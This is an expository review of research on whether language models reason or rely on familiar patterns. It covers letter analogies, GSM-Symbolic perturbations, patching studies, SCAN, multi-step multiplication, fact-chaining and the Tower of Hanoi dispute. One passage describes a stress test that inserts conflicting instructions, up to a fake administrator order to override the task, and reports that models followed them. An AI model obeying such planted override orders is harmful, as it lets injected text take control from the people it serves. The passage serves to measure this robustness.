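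Counting is also a poor explanation for the simplest puzzles. As Lewis and Mitchell point out, in the alphabet x y l k w b f z t n …, changing b f z t to b f z n only requires noticing that n follows t. Their comprehension check shows that GPT-4 could find the next letter without code. They also object that the code turned the puzzle into a numerical one, in which 5 6 7 8 becomes 5 6 7 9. On this view, GPT-4 recovered by translating an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. Still, it did so without instructions, and it had to work out which difference between the strings mattered.

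Even with code, GPT-4 was much better at some puzzles than others. On those without skipped letters, it got 28 of 30 right when the answer depended on the next or previous letter, but only 3 of 20 when it had to sort a string or repair a misplaced letter. Many of those wrong answers followed a different but valid rule. In one puzzle, x k l y w changes to x y l k w, which puts the letters in the order of the made-up alphabet but also swaps the second and fourth letters. Sorting h r q a j gives j r q a h, while swapping its second and fourth letters gives h a q r j. Across all the puzzles, such rules explain 46% of GPT-4's errors with code and 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. Such errors are weak evidence that either GPT-4 or people can't reason by analogy.

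An unfamiliar alphabet didn't make the simplest puzzles much harder for people who could study it. Lewis and Mitchell expected their participants to take 20 to 30 minutes over 14 puzzles, whereas the models had to answer at once. Their experiment shows that GPT-4's direct answers depended heavily on the familiar alphabet. Webb and colleagues show that GPT-4 could often find and apply the rule when allowed to use written reasoning and code. These conclusions are compatible, because the same model can use different procedures under different conditions.

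Later work on other models also points to familiarity. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B fell as alphabets departed further from the usual one. The researchers also looked for an internal representation of "next" that letter puzzles share with other tasks. As the alphabet became more shuffled, the representation in the letter puzzles should have gradually become less similar to the one in the other tasks, but they found no such gradient. They caution that differences between the tasks could be the reason.

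Small models can have trouble even with the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested a Gemma model on a puzzle in which the first of three letters moves back by one. After two examples, the model got that letter right only 23.6% of the time, though it always got the unchanged last letter right. It did much better when the letter moved forward. McCoy and colleagues' theory would predict this if the alphabet appears in text far more often forwards than backwards.

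### What if the gap disappears?

Researchers do not seem to have published reruns of the letter puzzles or the shift ciphers on the models of 2025 and 2026, but they have run comparable tests. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) gave models the formal rules of a small programming language and asked them to work out what programs do. Accuracy fell sharply for a broad range of models, including leading ones, when the rules gave symbols unusual meanings.

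*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) describes two ways of changing the symbols. One swaps familiar meanings, so that "+" means subtract and "<" means greater than. The other replaces the usual symbols with new ones. If the old meanings interfere, a model should do worse with swapped symbols than with new ones. If it does equally badly with both, it more likely has trouble following unfamiliar rules in general.

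The models of early 2025 also still performed unevenly across ciphers. *CipherBank* (2025) tested models including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and found none that was good at every cipher. On two of the ciphers, all the models often got names wrong. Names are hard to guess from context, so this fits the idea that models rely on probable text, though the benchmark didn't test that explanation directly.

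*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) compares chess positions at different distances from familiar ones, without changing the rules. In a well-known opening, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning suggested a standard move. In a position designed to break familiar patterns, it overlooked that its king was in check and suggested an illegal move. With moderate reasoning, it noticed the check. These are single examples, but they suggest that the same model can depend on familiar patterns when it does little written reasoning and apply the rules when it does more.

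If a newer model does equally well under the usual and the changed rule, its training may have covered more rules. There are only 25 shift ciphers, and a company could easily generate thousands of practice messages for each. A model could then learn 25 separate sets of substitutions and do equally well on all of them without learning a general rule for shifting letters.

Shuffled alphabets are a better test because 26 letters can be ordered in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways. No training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of these orders, so a model that succeeds on freshly shuffled alphabets must be using the order given in the prompt. In a small check of this kind, Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 with code did about as well on a new alphabet as on one that critics had already published, so it was probably not recalling published answers.

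A gap can also close because the model now writes out its steps. This is a real change of mechanism, but the model's direct answers may still depend on recall. Researchers can check by reducing the model's reasoning, as in the chess examples, and testing the changed rule again. A model that handles any new alphabet may also still rely on recall for the ordinary one, because recall gives correct answers on familiar inputs.

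## What does sensitivity to irrelevant details show?

Changing an irrelevant detail, such as a name, shouldn't make a problem much harder, though changing a rule can. If a word problem about Sophie's toys becomes one about Omar's toys, a procedure that uses only the quantities and how they are related will give the same answer. So if a model's answer changes, something other than the quantities and their relationships must have influenced it.

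A model can be sensitive to irrelevant details and still use the problem's structure. In one test problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both answered 185. They doubled Friday's number and added up the three days correctly, but then subtracted the five small kiwis. A model that ignored the structure would be very unlikely to miss the right answer by exactly five.

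### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used the kiwi problem in *GSM-Symbolic*, a study of 25 models. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems that many models may have seen in training, and replaced the names and numbers with blanks. They then filled in each problem 50 ways to make 50 sets of 100 problems. In another version, they added a clause that seems relevant but shouldn't affect the answer, like the remark about small kiwis.

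| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | New names and numbers, plus an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Scores also varied among the 50 sets. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, although both required the same steps. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were reproducing reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

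### How much of the effect is chance or harder arithmetic?

A model that makes occasional mistakes will score differently on different sets even if it always uses the same procedure. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, worked out how much variation to expect. If a model gets each of 100 problems right with probability p, the standard deviation of its score is:

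√(100 × p × (1 − p))

For p = 0.8, this is 4 points, and the best of 50 sets would typically score about 18 points above the worst. Gemma2-9B's gap is therefore unsurprising. It is even a little smaller than expected, probably because a model gets some problems right almost every time and others almost never.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a system that understands a problem should solve every version of it, at least when only the names change. Gemma2-9B sometimes failed renamed versions of problems it had solved, which shows that names have some influence. But a model with a sound procedure could also make occasional mistakes when the wording changes, so we can't infer from this variation which procedure the model uses.

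The new problems also had harder numbers. One original problem has 62 toys, but its template uses totals from 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated from tests of plain addition that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost across all the templates. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference was less than one point.

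Ivanova and colleagues could not distinguish the change in accuracy from chance in 21 of the 25 models. Three models did significantly worse on the new problems and one did better. Those 21 models may still have been affected. There were only 100 original problems, so for a model that scores 80%, a drop of less than about 8 points could be chance.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models, accounted for which problems shared a template, and found significant changes in eight. They also confirmed that the new problems contained larger numbers overall. When they accounted for this, only four changes were significant.

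The drops may not all have the same cause. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic, so it probably had trouble with calculation. Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when the prompt made it list the known quantities first, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. For Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data. They present these explanations as hypotheses for interpretability researchers to check.

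### Are the irrelevant clauses irrelevant?

The drop caused by the extra clauses is much too large to be chance, and Ivanova and colleagues found it significant in all 25 models. But a reader might reasonably think the kiwi problem mentions the five small kiwis because Oliver shouldn't count them.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a rerun with GPT-4o and two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their problems with irrelevant clauses, so the rerun used 945 new clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. With all 945 included, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. It rejected, for example, one saying that three of a basketball player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three. On problems with the 117 remaining clauses, no model's accuracy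 fell by more than about 2 percentage points, which could be chance.

This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original drop. But GPT-5.5 could have filtered out some clauses that cause real errors, because a model that tends to put every number into the calculation may also judge those numbers relevant. Claude Opus filtered less strictly, keeping 36% of the clauses, and the drop still disappeared.

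Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the 2024 errors. One problem gives the current prices of some school supplies, asks what Liam should pay now, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview answered $261.90, which is exactly 90% of that. No reasonable reading of the problem supports its answer. Newer models can still have trouble. *DAGGER* (2026), which tested word problems in Bangla, reports that distracting sentences lowered reasoning models' scores by 14 to 20 points.

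### Different edits find different boundaries

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) compared several kinds of edit to the same 100 problems. It tested four models on 4,473 edited problems, with up to five levels of severity for each kind of edit. The table shows each model's collapse point, the lowest severity level at which its accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the unedited problems.

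| Kind of edit | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | none | none | none | none |
| Typing errors | none | none | none | 2 |
| Formatting | none | none | none | none |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | 1 | none |
| Longer text with unneeded detail | none | none | 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The two strongest models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, collapsed only under conflicting instructions. The two weaker models had different weak points. Irrelevant sentences made GPT-4o-mini collapse but not Phi-4-mini, even though GPT-4o-mini solved 89% of the unedited problems and Phi-4-mini only 72%. We therefore can't predict from a model's overall score which edits will disrupt it.

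The conflicting instructions ranged from a mild suggestion to a fake order from an administrator to override the task. A model that obeys such an order may have understood the problem, so its failure shows which instructions it follows, not how it does arithmetic.

Golsefid also made some problems impossible to answer. When essential information was missing, the models correctly declined to answer 92% to 95% of the time. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, Phi-4-mini identified it 47% of the time and the other three only 7% or 8%. The models mostly did the arithmetic and gave a number. This is nearly the opposite of the kiwi error, because they ignored a fact that mattered.

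The models were prompted for a number, which may have made them less likely to object, but they still objected when information was missing. The scores also call for caution because GPT-4o-mini, which judged these responses, was itself one of the models that rarely flagged an impossible premise.

### Similar flips, different internal patterns

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, examined the internals of three open models whose answers changed after small edits to math problems. They made 677 pairs of GSM8K problems by replacing names or rewriting numbers, for example "$5" as "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original problem but failed the edited one.

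| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, rewritten numbers | Flips, all pairs | Restored by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% | 0 of 60 |

Some flips would happen even if the edits didn't lower accuracy. If a model has probability p of solving each version of a problem, and the outcomes are independent, it will solve the first and fail the second with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The flip rates for new names are near or below this limit, but those for rewritten numbers are well above it, so rewriting the numbers must have lowered accuracy.

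Mistral's rate is hard to believe, however, because to flip on 63.1% of these pairs, it must have solved at least 63.1% of the original problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured GSM8K accuracy of 39.7% for the version released just before this one and 56.2% for the version released just after. The problems in the pairs may have been easier than average, or the scoring may have missed some correct answers to the edited problems.

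To find where the flips arose, Han and colleagues tested 60 of them in each model by patching. They ran the model on the edited problem and, one layer at a time, swapped in internal states from the original problem at the places where the two texts differed. This usually restored the right answer at some layer in Llama-3-8B, but almost never did in the other two models.

Han and colleagues call Llama's failures localized, because a change in one place can undo them. They call Mistral's failures distributed and Qwen's entangled. Both of these types have low patching recovery, but they differ in which part of a layer matters more. Removing a layer's attention step restored more answers than removing its feed-forward step in Mistral, and fewer in Qwen.

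### Does the patching support this taxonomy?

A successful patch is informative, but an unsuccessful one could mean either that the failure is spread through the network or that the patch didn't work as intended. If a researcher replaces the differing words at the start of the network, the model effectively receives the original problem and should nearly always solve it. Recovery rates of 3 and 0 out of 60, even with the earliest layers included, are therefore suspicious. The replacement states may have ended up in the wrong positions, since "$5" and "5 dollars" may split into different numbers of tokens. Han and colleagues don't report checking for this.

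The evidence for two separate types in Mistral and Qwen is weaker still. In Mistral, removing one layer's attention restored 27 of 60 answers, and removing one layer's feed-forward step restored 21. In Qwen, the figures were 24 and 29. Differences this small could easily be chance. Removing a single component also fixed up to nearly half of these flips, which would be odd if the failures were spread throughout the network.

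Han and colleagues also tried to repair the failures, expecting the localized ones to be easiest to fix. Their best methods fixed 12.2% of Llama's flips, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. Llama's supposedly localized failures had the highest repair rate, as expected, but most of them remained, and the lead over Qwen could be chance. Each failure type is also based mainly on one model, so any other difference between the models could explain the results.

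*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) points out that patching results also depend on which prompts researchers compare, which states they replace and how they measure success. Llama clearly responded differently to this procedure from the other two models, so models with similar flips in their outputs may still differ internally. The evidence isn't enough to conclude that there are three types of failure.

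Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, used better controls to study distraction in Llama-3.3-70B. For each problem with a distracting clause, they wrote a version of the same length that mentioned the same numbers in a neutral description. If the model solved the neutral version but failed the distracting one, neither the length nor the extra numbers alone could explain the failure.

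The model showed signs of following an orderly procedure, in which it works out the problem's structure, plans the operations, fills in the numbers and calculates. The distracting clause seems to disrupt the planning. Replacing the internal states for the distracting question with those for the neutral one fully restored the right answer's probability when done at layers up to 22 of 80, but hardly restored it at all by layer 36. But the same decline appears in problems without a distracting clause, so part of it may just show when the model finishes taking information from the question.

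Qu and Gomes then ablated 297 attention heads in the layers where the planning seems to happen. Accuracy on problems the model normally solves fell from 100% to 2%, but only to 98% when they ablated the same number of random heads elsewhere. Doubling the output of 134 heads that had counteracted the distraction fixed 51% of the failures. This is evidence that a model can have a procedure for following a problem's structure and still be thrown off by an irrelevant clause.

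Doubling a similar number of random heads also fixed 19% of the failures. If an arbitrary change can restore the right answer, the model was probably already close to giving it. Without a similar control, we can't tell how many of Han and colleagues' repairs were also cases where the model was already close.

### Three explanations for a flip

An irrelevant edit to a problem may flip a model's answer because the model had memorized the original and the edit removed that advantage. The edit may instead have triggered a shortcut, such as multiplying whenever a problem mentions a discount. Or the flip may be noise near a decision threshold, where two answers were about equally likely and almost any small change could have flipped the result.

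The margin is the gap between the scores a model gives to its preferred answer and to the runner-up. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves, for image classifiers, that an edit can flip the answer only if:

margin ≤ change in the preferred answer's score + largest change in any other answer's score

The proof makes no assumptions about how the classifier works, so it should also apply to a language model choosing its next token. An edit that changes no score by more than 1 can't flip the choice if the margin is 3, but it can if the margin is 0.5. A flip therefore shows that the edit had a large effect only if the margin was large. In a long solution, a flip at one nearly tied token can change everything that follows.

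Many flips start from small margins. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed accents and apostrophes from French questions and added typing errors. The changes from right to wrong were concentrated among answers with the smallest margins. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that answers questions about medical images. In about 82% of pairs made up of one answer that flipped after rewording and one that didn't, the model had been less certain of the one that flipped.

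A model's answer can change even without an edit to the problem. When a computer processes several requests together, its calculations can round slightly differently, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how this changes which token the model picks when the top two have nearly equal scores. Researchers should therefore also rerun the unedited problem, under the same range of conditions as the edited versions, to see how often the answer changes.

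To separate a shortcut from noise, researchers can compare the edit with a neutral one of the same length and with the same numbers, as Qu and Gomes did. Noise should flip about as many answers with either edit, while a shortcut should flip more with the edit that triggers it. The wrong answers themselves also help separate the two. o1-preview's answer of $261.90 is what a model would get by applying the 10% discount, but noise could have produced many other wrong answers.

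To separate memorization from noise, researchers can compare a model's answers to a published problem with its answers to several rewordings. A model that has memorized the original wording should do better on it than on nearly all the rewordings, so most changes will be from right to wrong. If the changes are only noise, the model should do no better on the original than on the rewordings on average, and about as many answers should change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures changes in both directions. Han and colleagues' definition of a flip leaves out changes from wrong to right, so researchers can't run this test with their flip rates alone.

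To distinguish memorization from a shortcut, researchers can make the same kind of edit to a newly written problem. If a model also subtracts the small fruit in a new problem about lemons, memory of a published problem isn't the cause. If the edit lowers accuracy only on published problems, memorization is more likely. If a model gives the published answer even after the numbers have changed, that would be strong evidence of memorization, because a shortcut that used the new numbers would rarely produce that answer.

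## What does failure on new combinations and deeper problems show?

A model that has learned a general rule for "twice" should be able to apply it to a verb it has only seen on its own, while one that has only learned which actions go with which familiar phrases may fail. Compositional splits, which keep some combinations of familiar parts out of training, are meant to distinguish these two cases. A related test requires more steps in a row than the model has practiced.

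### Commands with a new verb

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced a test of this kind called SCAN. It has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and each command has one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read one word at a time.

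When the networks trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best one got 99.8% of the remaining commands right. In a second test, the training data included "jump" on its own many times and every command for walking, running and looking, but no commands that combined "jump" with other words. The best network got only 1.2% of those combined commands right. Training had included examples of how "twice" and "around" work with other verbs, so Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not extract systematic rules from their training data.

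The same test with "turn left" had a very different result, with the best network reaching 90.3% accuracy. Commands such as "walk left" also include a left turn, so the networks had seen that action in many sequences. Even so, the errors of one successful network don't look like those of a system that follows rules. All 45 errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. The network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the simpler "jump right and turn left".

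The "jump" test may be unfair, because nothing in the training data shows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. Lake and Baroni checked this by adding some combined "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining commands rose to 38.3% with 8 added, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner that already had a general rule for "twice" should need only one or two examples to apply it to jumping, so this gradual improvement supports their conclusion about these networks. However, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization.

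It is harder to say whether the architecture (the way the network's parts are arranged) caused the failures, though two results suggest that it matters. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better on SCAN than recurrent ones but made unsystematic errors. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports a large improvement from a recurrent network with a new design.

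But in 2023, Lake and Baroni got a standard transformer to handle new words in SCAN almost perfectly by changing the training. They gave it a long series of small exercises in which the meanings of the words kept changing, so it had to work them out from the examples in each exercise rather than remember them. The transformer still failed when it had to produce longer sequences than in training.

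This success shows that a standard network can learn this without special machinery for rules, but not that the earlier networks could have, since they were recurrent. *Jump to better conclusions* also mentions an experiment by Liska and colleagues, who trained many recurrent networks with the same architecture from different random starting weights. A few of them learned to combine functions, so the architecture can't be what stopped the others.

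Failure on a compositional split is therefore evidence about a network together with its training. To attribute the failure to the architecture, researchers need to identify which part causes it and show that changing that part helps.

### Partial calculations seen in training

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied problems that take many steps, such as multiplying long numbers. They represented each problem as a computation graph, in which every intermediate result is a point, with arrows to it from the numbers it depends on. To multiply 49 by 7, for example, we multiply 9 by 7 to get 63, write down the 3 and carry the 6. We then multiply 4 by 7 to get 28 and add the 6 to get 34, so the answer is 343. The depth of the graph is the length of its longest chain of steps, which here runs from 9 × 7 through the carry and the addition to the final answer.

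GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems. The same happened on logic puzzles and on a task of choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing two neighbors. After further training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practiced but failed on larger ones, even when it was taught to write out every step.

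To explain the models' successes, Dziri and colleagues checked whether the full calculation leading to each intermediate result in a test problem had appeared in training. These calculations were more common in training for the problems that the models got right. The researchers conclude that the models match parts of a problem to calculations from training instead of following a general procedure.

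The finding is compatible with other explanations. For example, a child who knows long multiplication also does better on problems made up of products they have practiced. A stronger test would change how often a partial calculation appears in training and keep everything else the same.

Dziri and colleagues also sorted the errors in the models' written steps. A local error is a step done wrongly on correct inputs, while a propagation error is a step done correctly on inputs that were already wrong. Propagation errors were usually more common, which the researchers take as a sign that models can do single steps but can't put them together. But we would expect the same pattern from anyone who makes an early mistake. If each of 20 steps uses the previous result and only the fifth is done wrongly, there will be one local error and 15 propagation errors.

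Correct answers that follow wrong steps are more revealing. One model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a problem size missing from its training. In 82.3% of its correct answers, at least one written step was wrong. If the model had worked out its answers from those steps, a wrong step would usually have led to a wrong answer, so it must often have reached the answer in some other way.

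As for the fall in accuracy with depth, small errors that add up could also produce it. *A model of errors in transformers* repeats the multiplication and list tasks with reasoning models from 2025, and spells out the method for the list task in the prompt. Its formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and the number of directions in which errors can push the model's answer. With two directions, the formula becomes:

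accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

Here c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, a model with 98% accuracy at 50 would still have more than 90% at 200. Accuracy can therefore fall steeply with length even when the model has the right procedure.

The formula matched the results on both tasks. This is modest support, since a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many smooth curves. But it can fail to fit, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at adding numbers until the prompt made the model use a fixed digit-by-digit method. Without that instruction, the model may have used different methods for numbers of different lengths.

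### Chaining facts and comparing facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) traced a failure on new combinations to a specific cause. They could do this because they controlled all of their models' training data and looked inside the models.

In their first task, a small transformer had to chain two facts. For example, Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, so Barack's wife was born in 1964. The model had to give the answer directly, without first writing "Michelle". Its training included 40,000 single facts about 2,000 invented entities, and 273,600 chains. The researchers left 5% of the facts out of every training chain. The model learned these unpracticed facts individually but never had to combine them during training.

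After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned more than 99% of its training data but could complete at most 9.2% of new chains of practiced facts. After about 50 times as many steps, it could complete almost all of these chains. Researchers call such a late improvement grokking. On chains of unpracticed facts, however, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

In the second task, the model had to compare two facts, such as two people's ages. It again improved late in training and learned some facts only on their own. This time it could also compare those facts. So these transformers can combine facts they have only seen separately, at least in some tasks.

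To find the difference, the researchers used patching and the logit lens, which reads an internal state as if it came from the last layer to see which token it would produce. When the eight-layer model chained facts, its first five layers looked up the first fact and stored the result, "Michelle". The upper layers then looked up Michelle's year of birth.

Each layer has its own weights, so a fact stored in the lower layers isn't available in the upper ones. The model therefore needs a second copy of any fact it uses as a second step. Training encouraged storing that copy only for facts that served as the second step in some chain, which the unpracticed facts never did. On a chain of unpracticed facts, the model still found "Michelle" in its lower layers, but her birth year wasn't stored in the upper ones. Comparing ages took only one copy of each fact, because the lower layers looked up both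 ages in parallel and the upper layers only had to compare them.

Wang and colleagues explain the late improvement by how much each method requires the model to store. Memorizing the training data requires storing 40,000 facts and 273,600 chains, or 313,600 items. Chaining facts requires at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. The model memorizes first, but training penalizes large weights, and in the long run this penalty favors the method that stores less. As expected from this explanation, the improvement came sooner with a stronger penalty and with more chains per fact.

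*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) disputes part of this account. It found that, on familiar data, transformers whose layers share weights follow the same path through the two facts before and after the late improvement. On this view, grokking brings memorized facts into a procedure the model already has.

### Layers that share their weights

If chaining fails because the upper layers lack a second copy of the facts, a model with the same facts in its upper and lower layers should be able to chain unpracticed ones. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the last four layers the same weights as the first four. The model began to chain unpracticed facts correctly, though it learned this much more slowly than new chains of practiced facts. The change left the model with fewer separate weights, so extra capacity can't explain the improvement.

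| Model | Task | Where it looks up the second fact | Result on unpracticed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Comparing | Lower layers | Succeeds |
| Ordinary | Chaining | Upper layers, which lack the fact | Fails |
| Two halves with the same weights | Chaining | Upper layers, which have the fact | Succeeds after long training |

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, took this idea further with looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. They trained a block of four layers on the same kind of data. The model failed completely on unpracticed facts when it ran the block only once, but it learned to chain them when it ran the block two or more times. An ordinary eight-layer transformer does as much computation as four layers run twice, yet it failed however long the researchers trained it, even though they could read the intermediate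 result inside it. A lack of computation therefore can't be the cause, which makes the storage explanation more convincing.

Storage doesn't explain every failure, though. *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes a looped model that was far from perfect on chains outside its training distribution, even though it had found the intermediate result before the second loop and the same layers could recall each individual fact within one loop. The paper investigates whether the model's representation of the intermediate result differs too much from its representation of the same entity in the input.

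*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports imperfect accuracy for its looped model on unpracticed facts. It compares this with earlier work by Yao and colleagues, who used the same kind of data to train models to write out the intermediate step and got nearly 100% accuracy. Once the model has written "Michelle", the name is an ordinary input token that passes through all the layers from the bottom. Writing out the step should therefore avoid both the storage problem and any problem with the form of the intermediate result.

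Kohli and colleagues also tested longer chains by training models on chains of up to 12 facts and then letting them run more loops than in training. A model trained with six loops could handle chains of 14 facts, and one trained with eight could handle 19. Without the extra loops, the models struggled on chains longer than those in training. Adding loops didn't change the weights, so the models already had a procedure for longer chains but lacked the computation to finish it.

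Too many loops made the answers worse. With more loops, the correct answer's lead over the runner-up grew and then shrank, and its peak was lower for longer chains. A looped model can therefore fail on a deep problem by stopping too early or running too long.

### The dispute over puzzles

A dispute about reasoning models also centers on whether a model lacks a procedure or can't carry it through. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models on puzzles that can be made gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks take at least 255. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another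 actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

Accuracy fell to nearly zero once a puzzle passed a certain size, which depended on the model. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were mostly well below their output limit. The models still failed at about the same point when the prompt included a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models don't develop general reasoning abilities beyond a certain level of complexity.

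Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests were at fault. River Crossing with six or more pairs has no solution if the boat holds three people, yet the researchers had counted these cases as failures. Long solutions to the Tower of Hanoi don't fit in a model's output. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take about 82,000, but some of the models could write only 64,000. One model stopped partway and wrote that it was doing so to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were few trials.

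The objection about River Crossing is right, and a revised version of Shojaee and colleagues' paper leaves out the impossible cases, as well as towers of more than 12 disks. But the output limit can't explain the main result. As Lawsen acknowledges, most models collapsed before nine disks, and a solution for eight takes only about 2,500 tokens. Lawsen suggests that models stop before reaching the limit. That would explain incomplete answers but not wrong moves, and with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40.

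The programs show that the models could state the method, or at least reproduce a famous piece of code, but not that they could carry it out for hundreds of moves. If the models already knew the method, it isn't surprising that putting it in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues also found no improvement on a puzzle with checkers, whose solution is probably less familiar. Together, the programs and the prompt results suggest that the difficulty was in carrying out the steps.

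In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the current position, so no single answer had to be long. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

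The River Crossing tests used only solvable cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 actor-agent pairs and a boat for four, but did worst with five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle has a simple solution, although it takes 197 crossings. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Every actor stays with the right agent, so this never breaks the puzzle's rule. A boat for three can't hold two pairs, so the model has to search for a less obvious solution. The number of moves alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model.

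### Which conclusions survive

The sudden collapse on the Tower of Hanoi is weaker evidence of a missing procedure than it looks, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time would finish 73% of five-disk puzzles but only 8% of eight-disk ones. Asking for a few moves at a time wouldn't prevent this, since one wrong move can still spoil the whole solution.

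*A model of errors in transformers* tested a similar explanation by asking for the first moves of a solution with 10 disks. The prompt gave an explicit method, and the researchers shuffled the disks' labels so a memorized solution would not work. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, following the formula for accumulating errors, which points to unreliable execution.

Shojaee and colleagues report two results that seem to count against accumulating errors as the explanation. In one, DeepSeek-R1 always picked its most probable token and still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out random token choices as the main cause, but not errors inside the network.

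They also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12. A single procedure with a constant error rate would make its first mistake after the same number of moves, on average, at both sizes. That number would vary greatly between attempts, so with 25 attempts per size, some of the difference could be chance. If chance doesn't explain all of it, the model may have used different methods for different sizes, as Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to do when adding numbers.

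More detailed tests can show which part of the execution fails. *LEAD* (2026) provides the best method in the prompt and makes the model write both its next move and the resulting position. If the model chooses the right move but records the wrong position, it has failed to keep track of the disks. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine kinds of puzzle, attributes sharp collapses on the Tower of Hanoi to the same kind of tracking failure.

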